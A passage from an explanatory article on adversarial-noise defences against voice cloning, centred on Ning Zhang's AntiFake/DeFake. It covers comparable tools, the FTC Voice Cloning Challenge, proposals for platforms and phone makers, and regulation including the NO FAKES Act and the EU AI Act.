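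The evidence on SafeSpeech is mixed. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, concluded that it could resist various attackers who adapt to the protection. Jin and colleagues found that a denoiser did little against a variant of it, whereas Liu and colleagues found that a related denoiser reduced the word error rate to 51%. One possible reason for the difference is that the attackers in Liu and colleagues' test trained a model on many denoised recordings, while those in Jin and colleagues' test cloned the voice from a reference clip.

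SpeechShield is also much faster than AntiFake. It learns a general perturbation for a speaker in advance, then adapts it to each new clip in a few steps. For clips averaging 3.4 seconds, it reached strong protection in 1.9 seconds on a powerful graphics card, while AntiFake took 24.3 seconds. This speed is enough for a livestream with a short delay. For stricter real-time use, Liu and colleagues suggest using fewer steps, which weakens the protection.

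SpeechShield makes the speaker sound less natural. Protected speech scored 2.12 on an automated naturalness rating, compared with 3.23 for speech with random noise added. SpeechShield also did badly against voice conversion, which turns one person's speech into another person's voice. An attacker using SeedVC got a clone with a similarity of 0.79 to the victim. Adding a term that pushes the speaker embedding away from the original, much as AntiFake does, cut this to 0.19, but Liu and colleagues treated that as outside the scope of their paper. They also warn that new cloning models and attacks may weaken existing defences, and plan to keep changing SpeechShield in response.

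## What he asks of platforms, phone makers and governments

Protective noise helps only if someone adds it before a criminal gets the recording, and few people will run a research tool on every video they post. In January 2024, when he entered DeFake in the FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge, Zhang gave his fullest answer on who should add it.

### The contest

The FTC wanted ideas that would protect consumers at one or more of three points:

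- Prevention or authentication, which limits the use of cloning software by people without permission.
- Real-time detection or monitoring, which spots a cloned voice during a call, for example.
- Post-use evaluation, which checks existing audio, such as voicemail, for clones.

Zhang entered DeFake in the prevention or authentication category. Under the FTC's rules, entries could earn up to 50 of 100 points for how well the idea would work and how feasible it was to deploy, 30 for resilience as technology changes, and 20 for putting responsibility on companies and sparing consumers. An entry that scored zero on any of these could not win a prize. An internal panel picked up to 20 finalists from one-page abstracts and optional videos. Three outside judges then read the finalists' explanations of up to ten pages.

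In April 2024 the FTC announced that three top entries from individuals and small organisations would split $35,000. They were DeFake; AI Detect, a detector from the company OmniSpeech; and OriginStory, the sensor system from Visar Berisha's team. Pindrop, whose detector checks calls in two-second chunks, won recognition but was too large to qualify for prize money.

NPR reported that the judges did not test the entries under real-world conditions. OmniSpeech claimed more than 99.9% accuracy for a tool that its chief executive said was not yet ready for independent testing. The rules also allowed entries that were still concepts. The award shows that three experts found Zhang's case persuasive, but it is not further evidence that the protection works.

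It is also unclear how DeFake differed from AntiFake. The FTC accepted work that was public before 16 November 2023 only if the entry added significant new features, and by 13 November AntiFake had a website with audio examples. Zhang's abstract describes the same principle but does not mention AntiFake, which he could hardly have named because entries had to be anonymous. He presumably described any new features in the longer explanation.

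### Why officials called it a watermark

In its announcement, the FTC called DeFake "a form of watermarking", and Ballard used almost the same words in the university's release, but neither explained the label. Zhang did not use the term in his abstract, where he wrote about perturbations and protective noises.

An audio watermark is normally used to identify a clip. For example, a company that sells synthetic speech might hide a pattern in its output so that software can later recognise it as AI-generated. FTC's *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024), a blog post about the contest by the agency's technology staff, describes a watermark as a mark that helps to trace where a piece of media came from. DeFake instead adds noise to real speech to mislead the criminal's synthesizer. The noise carries no message, and no software has to read it.

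The label probably comes from the method, since both techniques hide small changes in a sound file. The blog post also uses watermarking as its main example of prevention or authentication, the category Zhang entered.

If a fraudster strips the watermark from a synthetic clip, the clip may pass as real. Removing DeFake's noise from a recording, as Fan and colleagues later managed with AntiFake's, leaves a clean sample to clone. DeFake also does not mark cloned audio as fake, so a bank that receives it still needs a detector.

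### Platforms before consumers

Zhang wrote in his FTC entry that companies could use DeFake, and that consumers could use it through an app. But he thought "upstream actors", such as social media and streaming companies, were better placed to apply it, "for both performance and security". He did not explain why in his abstract.

AntiFake needs more computing power than most people have at home. At the speed Liu and colleagues measured, protecting an hour of speech would take about seven hours on a powerful graphics card. A platform could run it for its users, and could also protect people who have never heard of voice cloning, including those who appear in somebody else's video.

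A platform that kept the original files could also protect them again and replace the public copies as attackers improved, which few individuals would bother to do.

But central protection creates a security risk. A criminal could upload hours of clean speech, download the protected versions, and train a purifier on the pairs. If a large platform protected everyone's recordings the same way, that purifier might work on most of them. Platforms also have little commercial reason to add protection voluntarily. They would pay for the computing, their users would hear the noise, and some of the largest platforms belong to companies that develop speech models and have a use for clean recordings.

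It is hard to tell how strongly Zhang feels about company responsibility, because he was answering a set question. The FTC asked all entrants how their ideas would "place liability and responsibility on companies", and Zhang's paragraph on the subject has the same heading as the judging criterion, "Increased Company Responsibility, Reduced Consumer Burden". Two months earlier, MPR News had described a plan in which individuals would upload a voice track to an app or website before publishing a video. Zhang's preference for putting the responsibility on platforms appeared only after the FTC had asked about company responsibility.

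In his answer, Zhang said who should run the software, but not who should be liable if nobody does. The FTC's examples of upstream actors were phone networks, phone manufacturers, and companies that provide cloning technology or detection services. Zhang instead named companies that publish recordings, which makes sense given how DeFake works, and asked nothing of the companies that sell cloning tools.

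He suggested that consumers start the protection with a voice command through Alexa or Siri, to make it "accessible to different populations". This also addresses the FTC's question about whether people without technical skills and people with disabilities could use each idea. A voice command would be easier than the Python setup that AntiFake's public code needs, but Zhang did not explain in the abstract how the assistant would get a recording that someone was about to post.

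### Protection inside the phone

In June 2024 Zhang told St. Louis Public Radio that "we can embed this protection in the phone", which would involve phone makers. The phone would add adversarial noise when its owner talks to an unknown number. This would protect people who post nothing online, and the owner would not have to do anything during the call. The proposal is also better evidence of what Zhang himself wants, because no contest rule prompted it.

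Protecting a live call is much harder than protecting a finished recording, which AntiFake can work on for minutes. A phone would have to:

- add noise to each fraction of a second of speech without hearing the rest of the sentence, and with too little delay to disturb the conversation;
- protect the very first words, since the greeting is what Zhang is worried about;
- run on the phone's own processor without draining the battery, or send the audio elsewhere and accept more delay;
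- produce noise that survives the compression in a phone call, which discards detail that listeners would hardly miss.

A phone usually has a single owner, so it could model that person's voice in advance and prepare a perturbation to reuse. Newer tools such as Enkidu and SpeechShield save time in roughly this way. The phone's maker would probably have to build the feature in, because ordinary apps generally cannot alter call audio.

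Many unknown callers are honest, such as doctors' offices and delivery drivers, and they would hear the noise too. If a bank called and used speaker verification, the customer might fail, because the noise is meant to mislead software about who is speaking.

Like AntiFake, the feature could help the person who gets the scam call only if the person whose voice was copied had used it. In their blog post, the FTC's technology staff suggested using phones to verify calls instead, so that a patient could be confident that a call from the doctor's office really came from the office's device. This would help the person who answers, wherever the criminal got the voice sample, but phone makers, networks and messaging services would all have to take part.

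### How far his views on regulation go

Zhang's clearest statement on regulation is one sentence in the contest entry, which says it is "essential to establish regulations and technologies" so that people use voice cloning responsibly. He did not say which regulations he meant. He did not name a bill or propose a liability rule, licence or ban in the entry, the April 2024 university release, or his published remarks to NPR and St. Louis Public Radio. He may have gone further in the longer explanation he sent to the contest judges.

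Zhang did not comment on the NO FAKES Act in NPR's November 2023 story, although the story turns from AntiFake to consent and the bill. The act is a Senate proposal to make people liable for unauthorised deepfakes. The reporter brought it up, and Yael Weitz, a New York lawyer, explained what it would change.

The FTC took much more definite positions. On its contest page, it wrote that technology alone cannot deal with the risks of voice cloning and that policymakers cannot rely on self-regulation alone. In the blog post, its technology staff added that companies releasing AI tools that could be misused, without building in safeguards, may in some circumstances be liable for assisting illegal activity. Zhang's call for both regulation and technology fits with the position on the contest page, but the argument about liability is the FTC's.

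Rules for commercial services have little effect on a criminal who runs an open cloning model on a private computer, though a recording protected by DeFake might still hinder the cloning. Rules could help with voices that are already all over the internet, which DeFake cannot protect, because a cloning company required to check for the speaker's consent could refuse to copy them. So even if DeFake worked perfectly, there would be a good case for rules on cloning companies.

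### People who need a synthetic voice

Rupal Patel, a professor of applied AI at Northeastern University and a vice president at the AI company Veritone, worried instead about too much protection. She told NPR in 2023 that she hoped efforts to prevent misuse would not "end up throwing the baby out with the bathwater". Synthetic voices help people who can no longer speak, such as the actor Val Kilmer, who lost his voice to throat cancer. Developers need large sets of high-quality recordings to make good ones, and Patel called for a balance because they would not have those recordings if their use were completely restricted.

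This objection to AntiFake is fairly weak when individuals apply the tool themselves. They choose whether to use it, it changes only the copy they publish, and they can still give developers the clean original. The objection is stronger if platforms apply the protection, as Zhang prefers. If they did so by default, developers who rely on publicly available speech would lose a lot of usable material at once.

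Default protection could also more directly hurt the people Patel had in mind. Someone who has already lost their voice needs old recordings to rebuild it, and the only surviving ones may be videos on social media. If the platform had protected those videos, the new voice would sound like somebody else. Platforms could avoid this by keeping the originals and returning them to the speaker on request, though they would need a reliable way to check who was asking.

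### Adoption and the law by late 2026

Zhang said in November 2023 that AntiFake would be available within weeks, and NPR noted that it was unclear how the tool would scale. In February 2025 WashU included the method developed by Yu and colleagues in its public catalogue of inventions and reported filing a patent application. The entry lists no licensee and no platform or phone maker using the method, though a catalogue would not necessarily include them. It also overstates the testing by citing six synthesizers and describing five as black boxes. The tests in the paper used five synthesizers, only one of which was a true black box.

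The law has mostly targeted fake audio and the people who make or spread it, rather than protecting genuine recordings. The FTC's Impersonation Rule, which took effect in April 2024, covers scammers who pose as businesses or government agencies. The agency had also proposed extending it to scammers who impersonate individuals, for example by cloning a daughter's voice.

The NO FAKES Act would give people a federal right over their voice and likeness and make platforms liable for hosting AI replicas that they know the person did not consent to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, but Senator Ted Cruz, citing free speech, blocked an attempt to pass it without a formal vote on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill would require platforms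 to act only once a clone exists and they know about it, whereas Zhang wants them to act on the real recording before it is cloned.

The EU's AI Act requires professional users of AI to disclose deepfakes, with some exceptions, and requires the makers of generative tools to mark their output so that software can recognise it. The act as passed in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for both duties, but the European Commission later proposed giving the makers of tools already on the market more time to start marking output. A scammer who runs an open model at home can leave out these watermarks.
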